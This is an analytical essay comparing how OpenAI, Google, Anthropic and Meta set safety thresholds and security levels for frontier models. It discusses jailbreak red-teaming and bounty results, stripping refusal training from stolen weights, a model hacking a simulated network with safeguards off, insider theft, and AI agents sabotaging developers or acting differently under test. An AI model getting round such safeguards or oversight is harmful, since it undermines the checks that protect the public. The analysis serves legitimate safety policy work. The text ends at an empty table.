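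Nuclear weapons are an example of a harm that is severe and hard to measure. In April 2025 OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons from the areas it tracks to its Research Categories, which do not trigger safeguards by themselves. It explained that much of the necessary knowledge is classified, so nobody can fully study the subject outside a classified setting. It also cited physical barriers, such as access to fissile material. Meta likewise lists these weapons among its emerging risks, and stresses that getting materials is a much greater obstacle than getting expert information. Google includes nuclear and radiological weapons in the same threshold as chemical and biological weapons.

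The argument about materials gives a good reason to think that a model would add little. The argument about classified knowledge only explains why OpenAI cannot easily find out how much a model would add, which might equally be a reason for extra caution.

Suppose a hostile group uses a model to hold friendly conversations with millions of people over several years, and gradually turns many of them against vaccination. This slow harm has a plausible causal path and could kill thousands of people. It could well be net new, because nobody could previously afford personal conversations on that scale. But testers could hardly measure the danger. A study might last a few weeks, while the harm would build up over years among people who also listen to their friends, doctors and politicians. The campaign would probably fail the speed test too, because the deaths would come gradually and health officials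 would have time to respond.

OpenAI and Meta would therefore probably leave it out of their frameworks. OpenAI dropped persuasion, saying that it does not fit the criteria and that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. Meta accepts that some catastrophic harms unfold gradually or can be partly remedied, and says it deals with them through other safety processes.

Google has a threshold for harmful manipulation, which it labels exploratory. A model reaches it when it can systematically and substantially change what people believe and do in certain high-stakes settings, enough that one could reasonably expect additional harm on a severe scale. Google considers the slowness of this harm when deciding how strongly to protect the model's weights, but not when deciding whether to set a threshold for it. This seems the better approach, because a slow harm gives people time to respond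 only if someone is watching for it.

Anthropic's own tests also suggest that a threshold for one danger is a poor substitute for a threshold for another. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews new AI models, discusses the company's spring 2026 model Claude Opus 4.8 in *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card* (2026). A version of the model trained to help without refusing was better at running an influence campaign than Claude Mythos Preview, which was stronger overall. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's framework should cover persuasion.

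The filters also leave room for judgement. Meta lists fraud as a catastrophic outcome, but losses from fraud build up over months across many victims, and banks and the police can sometimes recover part of the money. It is not obvious why fraud counts as instantaneous or irremediable when a slow campaign of manipulation does not.

### Threats that nobody has named

Any such list covers only what its makers thought of. This is arguably a bigger problem for AI than for nuclear plants, because a single model has abilities in many fields and its developer did not deliberately design most of them. The lists do keep growing. Meta added loss of control over AI as a risk area only in April 2026, when it also began studying the use of AI to direct physical machines, such as swarms of commercial drones.

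Meta has the most developed reply, arguing that outcomes are more stable than abilities. Mass casualties from a cyberattack remain the outcome to prevent, whichever new ability makes the attack possible, so an unexpected route can often fit an existing category. Meta also holds periodic workshops to look for outcomes it has missed, and draws on serious incidents and near misses. Its highest risk level has a provision for new catastrophic risks "whose likelihood or severity we cannot adequately characterize or bound".

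That provision is unusual and useful because it lets Meta act on a danger before anyone has a proper test for it, but somebody still has to notice the danger. Meta uses general measures to decide which models to examine, including whether training took at least 10^26 arithmetic operations. However, testers then mostly look for the dangers already on the list.

Another reply is that some safeguards work whatever the threat. Strong security around the model weights hinders a thief even if nobody foresaw the thief's plan, just as portable pumps at a nuclear plant help whatever cut off the power. Some kinds of monitoring are similarly general. Classifiers are much less so because developers train them to recognise particular subjects, and a classifier for questions about biological weapons will not stop a plot that doesn't involve biology.

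On balance, the replies justify having a list of dangers, because nobody can test a model for a danger without some idea of what it is. They do not show that the current lists are long enough. Comparing the thresholds also shows that some of the gaps concern dangers everybody has named.

### Chemical and biological weapons

The four developers agree on a good deal, partly through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. OpenAI incorporates its feedback where appropriate, and Google cites the Forum's technical reports among the work that informed its framework. All four developers have thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, and define them by what the model would help people do rather than by its score on a particular exam. They differ over who those people are and what the model's help is compared with.

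| Threshold | Whom the model helps | To do what | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Novices, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Create known biological or chemical threats | Unlimited use of the tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody, if the model can do the work itself through connected equipment | Develop a highly dangerous new threat; or, for the model alone, produce a regulated or new biological threat | Not stated |
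| Google, Tracked | People with low to medium resources | Carry out attacks that could do significant but not severe harm | No generative AI |
| Google, Critical | People with low to medium resources | Cause additional expected harm on a severe scale | No generative AI |
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | Individuals or groups with, for example, undergraduate science degrees | Make or obtain, and use, weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage | Not stated |
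| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-resourced team without a world-leading specialist | Design and use new weapons with effects at least comparable to those of COVID-19 | The best AI models of 2023 |
| Meta, High and Critical | Small groups of low or moderate skill; well-resourced groups of high skill | Less skilled groups: known weapons of medium impact. Highly skilled groups: known or new weapons of high impact | No general-purpose AI, though its trials use a different comparison |

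OpenAI was rewriting the document in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), so the wording may change.

OpenAI classifies people by skill, Google classifies them by resources, and Meta and Anthropic mix the two. Someone can have one without the other. A rich cult with no scientists is well resourced but unskilled, while a disgruntled microbiologist working alone is skilled but has few resources.

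OpenAI's wording also leaves out the microbiologist. The High threshold concerns novices who want to make known threats, and the Critical threshold concerns experts who want to make new ones, so neither covers an expert who wants help with a known threat. This omission matters because a model may well become useful to experts before it becomes useful to novices. Someone with laboratory experience can spot a model's mistakes and use advice that would mislead a beginner. Meta covers this case with a scenario in which highly skilled people produce a known high-impact weapon.

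None of the thresholds in the table specifies a state as the recipient of help. In March 2025 Anthropic added one for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states, but its current policy does not include it. Meta says it has considered both state and non-state attackers, but its biological scenarios do not distinguish between them. Developers leave states out probably in part because a government with its own laboratories needs a model less than a small group does. That reason is less convincing for a poor state with few scientists.

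Google introduced Tracked Capability Levels in April 2026 to catch risks that are significant but not severe. The Tracked and Critical levels for weapons involve the same attackers and differ only in the harm those attackers could do. A model that reaches either level needs an assessment of the risk left after safeguards, but only the Critical level also requires a safety case, a structured argument that the developer has reduced the risk to an acceptable level. Google has one other Tracked level, for stealth and situational awareness, and none yet for cyberattacks or manipulation. The line between significant and severe harm is a matter of judgement, because the framework doesn't define it by a number of deaths or a sum of money.

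Meta applies its High and Critical levels to the same scenarios. A model is High if releasing it could "substantially contribute" to one of them. It is Critical if merely continuing to develop it could do so, or if the model would "uniquely enable" a scenario and Meta cannot reduce the risk in the planned release. Meta defines contributing substantially as being a material factor, and uniquely enabling as being an essential controlling factor. Until April 2026, "uniquely enable" was the main standard for both levels. The new wording should cover more models, especially now that several companies have models of similar ability and none of them may be essential. However, the same revision also weakened Meta's response to a model at the Critical level, from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations".

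### The choice of baseline

Whether a model helps someone depends on what they could have done without it. This comparison stays steady as models improve only if the baseline is fixed, for example at the tools of 2021, rather than updated as new models come out.

Suppose each generation of models makes a novice one and a half times as likely to succeed as the last, and the threshold is a threefold increase. The third generation crosses the threshold if the developer measures from a fixed baseline, since 1.5³ is about 3.4. But no model ever crosses it if the developer compares each one only with its predecessor, even though by the fifth generation a novice is more than seven times as likely to succeed as at the baseline.

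OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all use fixed baselines in at least some of their thresholds, though the dates differ. Meta's baseline is less clear. Its "net new" test compares the outcome with a world without general-purpose AI, and its cyber scenarios compare it with what is feasible without frontier AI. But in its definition of an uplift study, an experiment that measures how much a model helps people, the control group has textbooks, the internet and existing AI models. Such a study measures what a model adds to existing ones, so the result could be close to zero even for a model well above the level that the scenarios describe.

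Fixed baselines also have a drawback, since they become outdated. It is already difficult to find people who work as they did in 2021, and some of the changes since then, such as cheaper laboratory equipment, have nothing to do with AI. Even so, an old baseline that everyone understands seems better than a new one that rises every few months with little notice.

### Cyberattacks

The cyber thresholds mostly do not mention a person at all.

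| Threshold | What the model can do | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Existing bottlenecks |
| OpenAI, Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or carry out new kinds of attack from a high-level goal | Not stated |
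| Google, Critical | Help with high-impact attacks enough to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale | No generative AI |
| Google, Tracked | No such level | |
| Anthropic | No such threshold | |
| Meta, High and Critical | Contribute substantially to breaking into typically defended systems, to finding critical flaws in popular software, or to large-scale fraud | The cost or time needed without frontier AI |

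Meta's framework as a whole distinguishes attackers of high and low skill, but its cyber scenarios do not, probably because a cyberattack requires no physical work. A biological weapon requires somebody to obtain materials and work with them, so that person's skill matters even if the model's advice is perfect. A capable model can carry out a cyberattack by itself, in which case the attacker only needs to be able to describe a goal.

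OpenAI assessed Astra against its Critical threshold, which a model can meet in either of two ways, as the company repeated while preparing Astra for release. The first is to identify and develop working "zero-day" exploits, which use flaws the software's maker does not yet know about. A model with tools must be able to do this without human intervention, for flaws of all severity levels, in many hardened real-world critical systems. The second is to devise and execute entirely new strategies for attacking hardened targets, from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

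These conditions describe different dangers. A model could meet the condition on zero-days by applying familiar methods widely enough, while one ingenious campaign might meet the condition on new strategies. The wording is fairly concrete by the standards of these documents, but OpenAI does not say how many systems are "many" or how strong a system's defences must be for it to count as hardened. Read literally, "all severity levels" could even exclude a model that found only the most dangerous flaws, although nobody is likely to insist on that reading.

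Meta's scenario concerns software flaws that teams of human experts would need a month or more, on average, to find, and that a model could find and exploit for much less money or time. This threshold is easier to apply than a general reference to severe harm, but it too will become outdated. Once defenders routinely use AI to search their own code, the remaining flaws will be those that are hard for AI to find, and the human time needed to find them will no longer be a good measure of how exposed the software is.

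Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no cyber threshold, although the company tests its models for cyber ability and applies safeguards against misuse. Mowshowitz calls this "more than a little nuts", even if it works out in practice. Mowshowitz also believes that cyber ability was the only reason Anthropic judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. If so, the company made one of its most cautious decisions because of a danger for which its framework set no threshold. That speaks well of the decision, but it leaves outsiders with no published standard for judging whether Anthropic treats its next model the same way.

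### Anthropic's revised threshold for new weapons

On May 26, 2026, Anthropic changed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The earlier wording, still in use in April, covered AI that could "significantly help threat actors" make or obtain such weapons and use them. One example of these actors was a moderately resourced team with expert support. The weapons had to be capable of causing far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19.

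Under the new wording, Anthropic looks for a model that can "functionally substitute" for the scarce human expertise that it considers the main barrier to developing new weapons. A well-resourced team using such a model could design and deploy a weapon from start to finish, when it would otherwise have had to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists. According to the footnotes, there are perhaps hundreds of these specialists, "otherwise" means a world with only the best AI models of 2023, and the weapon's effects would be comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse.

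Some cases show how the coverage has shifted:

| What the model does | Wording before May 26, 2026 | Wording since then |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces the specialist, for a weapon far worse than COVID-19 | Covered | Covered |
| Replaces the specialist, for a weapon about as harmful as COVID-19 | Not covered | Covered |
| Speeds up a team that already has a specialist, for a weapon far worse than COVID-19 | Covered if the help is significant | Not covered |
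| Eases several lesser obstacles for a team that still needs a specialist, for a weapon far worse than COVID-19 | Covered if the help is significant | Not covered |

Anthropic wrote on its policy page that it made the change "to better track the threat model of concern". In the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, which reports the model's tests and safeguards, Anthropic called the change a clarification of what the old threshold had always meant. It said its past arguments for why a model had not crossed the old threshold would also apply to the new one.

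Mowshowitz disagrees, and points out that the policy itself calls the change a revision. Mowshowitz argues that the new threshold is strictly harder to reach, because it counts only one barrier and assumes that removing it is necessary. A lack of top specialists is one of many obstacles to a new weapon, which together form a kind of defence in depth. A well-funded state programme might also succeed with second-tier scientists. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* likewise describes the change as a revision that makes the threshold harder to reach.

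The critics are right that the new wording requires more help from a model, which is likely to matter more in practice than its other changes. But the threshold is not quite "strictly harder" to meet, because the new wording also lowers the severity a weapon must have. Whether the change is dangerous depends largely on which of the two five-stage plots is more realistic. If one scarce skill is what stops people, Anthropic is watching for the right thing and has described it much more precisely than before. If many moderate obstacles stop them, a model could make an attack several times more likely without replacing a specialist.

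Anthropic's claim of continuity has some support. The company had judged that Mythos Preview did not cross the old threshold because it was weak at open-ended scientific reasoning, strategic judgement and choosing between hypotheses. A leading specialist would need these skills, so Anthropic was apparently already thinking along the lines of the new test. But the published standard at the time was significant help, which a model can give without any of these skills.

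The new threshold is also difficult to test directly, because Anthropic cannot realistically ask several hundred of the world's leading specialists to compete with its model on a weapons project. It uses narrower tasks instead. In one, run with the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics, the model has to design genetic sequences from a small set of experimental results. Since 2018, 57 people from the top of the US job market in machine learning for biology have attempted the task, with instructions to spend no more than two or three hours on it. Anthropic describes a good result as a necessary but insufficient sign of the ability to design new biological sequences. A poor result is therefore more informative than a good one, which does not show whether a model could guide a project that lasts for months.

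For Opus 4.8, Anthropic ran only automated biological tests. It skipped trials with human participants because it judged that the model did not advance beyond Mythos Preview. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* objects that Opus 4.8 did better than Mythos Preview on two of the chemical and biological evaluations, and that rewriting the threshold was itself a reason to test again. Mythos Preview scored higher on most of the other measures, so Anthropic's conclusion may well be right, but it depends on an earlier judgement of Mythos Preview that Anthropic made under the threshold's old wording.

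A model just below the novel-weapons threshold still has safeguards, so the practical stakes are smaller than the argument might suggest. Anthropic already applies its protections against known weapons to Opus 4.8. If a model crossed the threshold, the company would extend protections at least as strong to more kinds of use, identify the most worrying routes to a weapon and advise governments on them. Just below the threshold, however, the safeguards may not cover the research questions that matter most to an expert team.

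The new wording leaves out people who already have the expertise to develop such weapons, and Anthropic's own assessment is least certain about them. Anthropic considers the help that Opus 4.8 gives to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons to be limited, but it acknowledges uncertainty about how far the model might speed up the experts' work. As a modest remedy, Mowshowitz suggests that Anthropic state explicitly whenever a model crosses the old threshold but not the new one.

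## The attackers that safeguards must withstand

A science graduate who wants a model's help with a weapon first has to get past the developer's safeguards. They could use the model as a customer and find a jailbreak, or steal the weights and run the model elsewhere. Developers plan for these two attackers separately and usually assume that the thief is more capable.

### Misusing a model and stealing it

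A customer's requests normally run on computers that the developer or a partner controls. The developer can screen them, keep records, close the account and fix a weakness once somebody finds it. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard for released models relied on this control. It required the company to show that it would find and fix jailbreaks quickly enough that they did not meaningfully help anyone cause a catastrophe. Such safeguards can fail occasionally and still be effective.

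A thief who has the weights escapes all of this. The classifiers and monitoring stay on the developer's computers. The model's training to refuse comes with the weights, but the thief can probably undo it with modest further training. Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that for this reason a model might be unable to pass its jailbreak tests once the weights were public. The developer cannot patch or recall the stolen copy, and if the thief posts it online, anyone can copy it.

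The theft of a leading model is somewhat less damaging because running it takes a lot of expensive hardware, although a thief can rent the hardware, and because newer models will overtake the stolen one. But a model that can help a novice build a weapon can still do so three years later, so age reduces the thief's lead over rivals more than it reduces the danger.

Some attackers fit neither description. An employee may be able to use a less restricted internal version of the model without stealing anything. Google considers background checks and limits on access sufficient against this for now. A rival can also distill a model by questioning it at length and training its own model on the answers. Anthropic originally promised protection against distillation under its ASL-2 standard, the level below ASL-3, but dropped the promise in October 2024 because the models under that standard had not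 reached a dangerous level.

### RAND's scale

The usual way to describe a thief of model weights comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur et al., 2024), a report by the American research institute RAND. It sorts attacks into five categories of "operational capacity" (OC), according to the people, time and money an attacker puts into a single operation. Each category has a matching security level (SL).

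| Category | Typical attack | People | Time | Budget | Level that should stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | One person with general security skills | Days | Up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One such person, with their own tools | Weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Months | Up to $1 million | SL3 |
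| OC4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people from various professions, including spies | A year | Up to $10 million | SL4 |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, with expertise years ahead of what is public | Years | Up to $1 billion | SL5 |

This is much closer to a design basis threat than anything in the developers' own frameworks, because it describes the attacker in numbers. Unlike the NRC, RAND can publish its numbers, because they do not describe the defences of any particular site.

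The categories describe operations rather than attackers, and the same intelligence agency might spend ten million dollars on one AI company and a billion on another. A developer therefore has to judge both how capable a state is and how badly it wants the developer's model. That judgment will change as the model improves.

Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* summarizes a report co-written by the security company's chief executive. The summary counts 38 distinct ways to attack, and the report estimates which attackers could manage each. The higher security levels call for fewer copies of the weights, fewer people with access and fewer outside connections. At SL5, the weights sit on a completely isolated network. Nevo and colleagues judged in 2024 that stopping the most capable states was not yet possible and would take years of research and help from national security agencies.

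Later work has mostly extended the scale rather than changed it. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* applies the five attacker categories to the know-how behind a model and finds 44 ways to attack it. Know-how is much harder to guard than the weights, because it is spread across documents, code and people's memories, and an employee can give some of it away in a short conversation. A thief who has the know-how but not the weights still has to pay for a training run, which only a well-funded company or a state could afford.

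Neither Google's framework nor Anthropic's calls for SL5 at any threshold, but work towards it has begun. The SL5 Task Force has been drafting designs for data centres that could reach SL5, since buildings and chips take years to change. By April 2026 Anthropic had launched "moonshot" research projects to look for unconventional ways to defend against the world's best-resourced attackers.

### What Google and Anthropic choose

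| Threshold | Recommended protection for the weights |
|---|---|
| Google: weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation | Security Level 2+ |
| Google: AI has substantially accelerated AI development | SL3 |
| Google: AI can fully automate the work of any of its AI research teams | SL4 |
| Anthropic: known chemical and biological weapons | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Anthropic: novel chemical and biological weapons | Roughly SL4 |
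| Anthropic: automated research | Roughly SL4 |

These are recommendations for the whole industry. For known weapons, Anthropic also plans to keep its ASL-3 protections or better ones.

In April 2026 Google raised its recommended security level for misuse from Security Level 2 (SL2) to SL2+, which adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. The European Union's code of practice asks developers to plan for roughly the same attackers. Google's examples of these measures include teams dedicated to insider risk, background checks on staff with sensitive access, and mock attacks that imitate a well-resourced adversary. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review from the research organisation GovAI, calls the change especially valuable now that more people recognise insiders as a serious risk.

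RAND's scheme places insiders and well-resourced criminals in OC3, the group that SL3 is meant to stop, but Google asks for less than SL3. Google explains that the people who would gain most from a model's help with weapons have low or medium resources and are unlikely to attack with the strength of an OC3 group. That is probably right, but Google is assuming that the thief and the user are the same person. A criminal gang with no interest in weapons could steal the weights to sell or hold for ransom, and somebody could then publish them. Google describes a leak of such a model as potentially "highly damaging".

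Google's reasoning about cyberattacks is more candid. It accepts that well-resourced states might want a model that greatly helps attackers. It still stops at Security Level 2+, because defenders can automate too and stronger security would slow innovation. Outsiders can at least dispute this reasoning, since Google states the threat separately from the drawbacks of stronger security.

It is harder to check whether Google has reached any of these levels, because Google adopts RAND's goals but not its specific measures, and says only that the extra measures "may include" the examples it lists. This is consistent with RAND's warning against treating its measures as a compliance test, but it means that two companies could both report SL3 and have quite different defences.

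Anthropic listed the attackers for ASL-3 by type. The standard covered hacktivists, criminals, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, most employees, and state programmes that use untargeted attacks. It excluded state programmes that target Anthropic in particular, and about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources and can devise new attacks from unknown software flaws.

Anthropic excluded these groups because it expected further tests to confirm that the model would not make them much more dangerous. That is plausible for a state with its own weapons laboratories. But such a state might steal the weights for commercial or military reasons, and its contractors might then lose them. The state would have a strong reason to keep the weights to itself, so this gap is arguably smaller than the one about criminals. American nuclear rules also excuse plant owners from defending against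 foreign states, but a regulator made that exclusion, whereas Anthropic made its own.

The recommendation of roughly SL4 in Anthropic's rewritten 2026 policy covers only attackers outside a credible safety regime, so developers inside the regime would not have to treat one another as threats. The idea is that theft matters most when it gives a powerful model to someone careless, and a thief bound by the same safety rules is less of a worry.

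The assumed attacker therefore depends on politics. If every leading AI power joined an effective regime, the strongest attackers outside it would be much weaker, and SL4 might be ample. No such regime exists yet, so the strongest plausible thief of a model that can automate AI research is a leading state that gives the theft top priority. That is an OC5 operation, and RAND designed SL4 for OC4. So "roughly SL4" is enough only if such a regime is created or the leading states treat the theft as a routine operation.

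The question is already practical, because in November 2026 Anthropic determined that AI progress had met the company's threshold for automated research. Its own plan for that threshold includes the moonshot projects and closer monitoring of its AI development, but no commitment to SL4.

### Anthropic's case for leaving out insiders

On May 14, 2025, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 safeguards must withstand. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under that standard.

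"Sophisticated" here referred to an insider's access, not their skill. It meant anyone who had standing access to the systems that process the weights or could request temporary access. A brilliant hacker in the sales department without such access would count as a basic insider. The exclusion therefore covered the employees best placed to steal the weights.

Anthropic gave its argument in the policy's changelog. Laid out in steps, it runs as follows:

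1. The danger from known weapons comes from large numbers of people having an unguarded model.
2. They are more likely to get one through a universal jailbreak, which works on almost any request, than through theft.
3. Few employees could steal the weights, so they do not add much to the risk.
4. The danger from automated AI research generally comes from AI systems sabotaging the company from inside, which does not require theft.
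5. ASL-3 therefore does not need to protect against sophisticated insiders, or against insiders working for a state.

Designing against **large numbers of people** fits the threshold, which concerns people with basic technical training. Each is unlikely to succeed even with help, so the risk grows with their number. But the threshold also covers groups, and one determined group with a stolen model could retrain it and query it for a year without anyone watching.

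Jailbreaks are very probably more likely than theft, but a leak is permanent, while a jailbreak lasts only until the developer fixes it. Suppose people find ten universal jailbreaks a year and each works for three days, giving the public an unguarded model for 30 days a year. Suppose there is also a 2% chance each year that an insider leaks the weights, and that the leaked model stays useful for three years. That adds an average of 0.02 × 1,095, or about 22 days. The leak is far less likely than a jailbreak but adds about three-quarters as much exposure as all ten jailbreaks. If better classifiers halved the number of jailbreaks, they would account for only 15 days, less than the leak.

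**Few employees could do it.** One is enough. If a hundred employees have the necessary access and each has a 1-in-5,000 chance per year of stealing the weights, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − 1/5,000)^100 ≈ 2%

which is the figure assumed above. Nobody knows the true number, and good controls would lower it. The number also depends on outsiders, who can bribe or threaten an employee. This creates an odd gap in the standard. Corporate spies were within its scope, but if they paid an engineer who had access to the weights, the theft would come through a sophisticated insider and fall outside it.

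Sabotage generally does not require theft, but theft still matters when a model can do AI research, because a thief could use it to build a more powerful model. This is Google's main reason for recommending SL3 once AI has substantially accelerated AI development. The threshold Anthropic had in mind, the ability to replace an entry-level researcher, is probably lower than Google's. Anthropic still required the ASL-3 security standard at that threshold, and because that standard is meant to protect against theft, the requirement suggests that Anthropic thought theft mattered there too.

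Together, these points justify spending more on defences against jailbreaks than on defences against insiders, but not leaving out the best-placed insiders altogether. Anthropic's published plans for ASL-3 did include measures against these insiders, such as allowing only temporary access, requiring approval by several people and running an insider threat programme, and the company promised to improve these protections. So the exclusion probably changed what the company had to prove more than what it did. That still matters, because a standard is supposed to hold when a company is busy or short of money. The NRC, by comparison, requires nuclear plants to plan for attackers who have help from an insider.

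### How much effort a jailbreak should take

No safeguard stops every jailbreak, so developers have to decide how hard jailbreaks should be to find. To meet its ASL-3 standard, Anthropic had to show that attackers with realistic resources were "highly unlikely" to get dangerous help consistently. The company deliberately did not set a number of hours, level of access or pass mark for the tests. It argued that a sensible pass mark depends on how well it monitors users and how quickly it can respond.

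OpenAI reported in September 2026 that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of getting through Astra's refusals within about eight tries. Attempts are not independent, and OpenAI also has classifiers and account checks, but the calculation shows why the refusal rate is not enough by itself. A rate of 91.5% may be plenty if OpenAI closes an account after three suspicious requests, while even 99% may be too low if nobody monitors the attempts.

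Developers estimate the effort needed to break safeguards mainly by paying red teams (testers who play the attacker) for a certain number of hours or by offering the public a bounty for a jailbreak. For an early version of its classifiers, Anthropic recruited 183 people, who spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more without finding a universal jailbreak.

If a jailbreak took 1,000 hours to find on average, the chance of finding none in 3,000 hours would be about 5%. The test is therefore fairly good evidence that the average is more than 1,000 hours. But five people working full time would spend 1,000 hours in five weeks, so the result does not rule out a small, patient team finding a jailbreak. In a public challenge in February 2025, 339 people attacked a later version for an estimated 3,700 hours, and four of them got through all eight levels.

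A bounty gives a rough estimate of what it costs to find a jailbreak. If a $20,000 reward goes unclaimed for months, the people who tried probably could not find one for less than $20,000 worth of their time. This is little evidence about people who never tried, and a criminal may not want to hand over a working jailbreak at any price the developer offers.

These early tests still matter because Anthropic now promises classifiers at least as robust as its first ones. It also aims for its internal red team to be better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bounty programmes combined. That target is ambitious, but it depends on who takes part, so a company could meet it more easily by running a bounty that attracts few skilled participants.

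OpenAI checks that old jailbreaks remain fixed, attacks new models with automated red teams, and refuses a wider range of requests from accounts it considers risky. It also has a team on call at all hours and is working with other companies on a common rating for jailbreaks. A shared rating would help outsiders, who currently cannot compare the attackers that different companies assume.

### When a model supplies the skill

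RAND's categories use money, staff and time partly as a stand-in for skill. That worked well in 2024, when anyone who wanted ten experts for several months had to find and pay them.

On December 1, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* gave a reason to doubt that it still does. Zero Energy is the hardest simulated company network that the institute, a government research body, has built. It has stronger security controls than the institute's earlier networks and no deliberately planted route to the goal. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 of its runs without human help, at a median cost of $168. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. In April, the best result on a small, weakly defended network was still three successes in ten attempts, which the institute recorded for Claude Mythos Preview.

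The conditions favoured the model. The institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, so a customer of the public version would not get the same help. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A real defender might have noticed an intruder during the quickest run, which took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

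Evidence also suggests that AI models still cannot match the most skilled humans. Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra, the version before 6.2, on finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top group, "Elite".

Even with these limits, the lower categories look out of date. An OC1 attacker is an amateur with up to $1,000, which would pay for about six runs at the median cost. With a model like GPT-6.2 Astra stripped of its safeguards, such a person could probably mount attacks beyond an amateur's ability. SL1 and SL2, which are meant to stop attackers with small budgets, may no longer do so.

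The top categories remain more distinct because those attackers' strength comes only partly from technical skill. A state can recruit an employee, enter a building, intercept communications and protect its hackers from arrest. An attacker cannot get most of these abilities by spending $168 on a model. The gap between OC2 and OC3 has probably shrunk a great deal, while the gap between OC3 and OC5 has shrunk less.

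Cheap attacks may also become more frequent, which the categories do not capture. Suppose a developer's security stops 99% of serious attempts. With 20 attempts a year, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 18%. With 500 attempts a year by attackers who are no stronger, it is over 99%.

For now, an attacker needs a capable model without safeguards, which might be jailbroken, stolen, or released with public weights. In 2025 the AI Security Institute found that models with public weights were 6 to 10 months behind the best ones at cyber tasks, and the gap has since narrowed. If it stays that size, in 2027 anyone could download a model about as skilled as Astra. But the institute warns that the lag it measured may not predict how soon such models will match the most recent jumps in capability.

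Defenders can use the same models to find and fix their own flaws, and a developer has better models than most of its attackers. This may not be enough if organisations act slowly. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now.

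The scale would be fairly simple to fix. RAND or its successors could add to each category the best model the attacker is likely to have, and update that entry every few months. A developer would then test its defences against, for example, one person with $10,000 and the best downloadable model. Companies that hold the leading models should also test against an attacker using those models with their safeguards off, because an insider may have access to them.

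### Weaknesses in cryptography

Security levels also assume that there are things an attacker cannot do. Almost every scheme for protecting weights relies on encryption to keep stored files secret and on digital signatures to show that a software update is genuine. If the mathematics behind these fails, several layers of defence that depend on it can fail together.

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their tests of unreleased models had separately turned up flaws in certain cryptographic methods on which internet security depends. Because the flaws are mathematical, they were there from the start, long before the models found them. The companies do not consider them an immediate threat to the public, and say the weaknesses do not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026)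 describes a week of conflicting warnings that had rattled markets.

An earlier sign came in July, when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described improved attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Those attacks did not affect systems in use, but the December findings concern cryptography that people rely on today.

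The two companies did not name any algorithms or publish their methods, which is sensible but leaves outsiders unable to tell whether the weaknesses affect the protection of model weights. Both companies are moving their own systems to the newer standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned, and are moving their critical systems sooner. They have also tightened security around their most capable models.

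Until the two companies finish moving to new encryption standards, they depend partly on other attackers not knowing what the companies know. RAND attributed expertise "years ahead" of public knowledge only to OC5, its category for the most capable states. The companies now appear to have reached something like that level in one field with the help of their models. A foreign agency might have found the same weaknesses earlier and kept them secret. It might also have recorded encrypted traffic, hoping to read it later, and the new standards would not protect those recordings.

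The discovery also makes the unreleased models more attractive to steal, because a stolen model may be able to find more such weaknesses, including in the systems that guard other companies' weights.

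## The model itself as a source of harm

Leading developers use AI agents, which are models that work through a task by themselves with software tools, to write code and run experiments. A spy who wants a company's model weights has to get into the company first, but an agent that did something harmful might not need to break in anywhere, because it would already be inside.

A model's aims are harder to determine than an attacker's. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission can assume that attackers on a nuclear plant want to release radiation and are willing to die for it, and then consider what they could carry. A developer that assumed every copy of its model was as hostile as these attackers could hardly use the model. Developers therefore have to estimate how likely the model is to misbehave as well as how much damage it could do, and these estimates may change from one task to the next.

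Customers can misuse a model only once they have access to it, but the model itself can do harm as soon as its developer gives it tools in training. A developer that waits until just before release to assess this risk may be months too late.

Unlike an employer who suspects a human insider, developers can put a model through the same situation a thousand times, read the reasoning it writes out, and retrain it if they find a problem. How much this helps depends on whether the model behaves the same way in tests as it does in actual use.

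### Where three developers draw the line

| Developer | What brings the rule into play | What should follow | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
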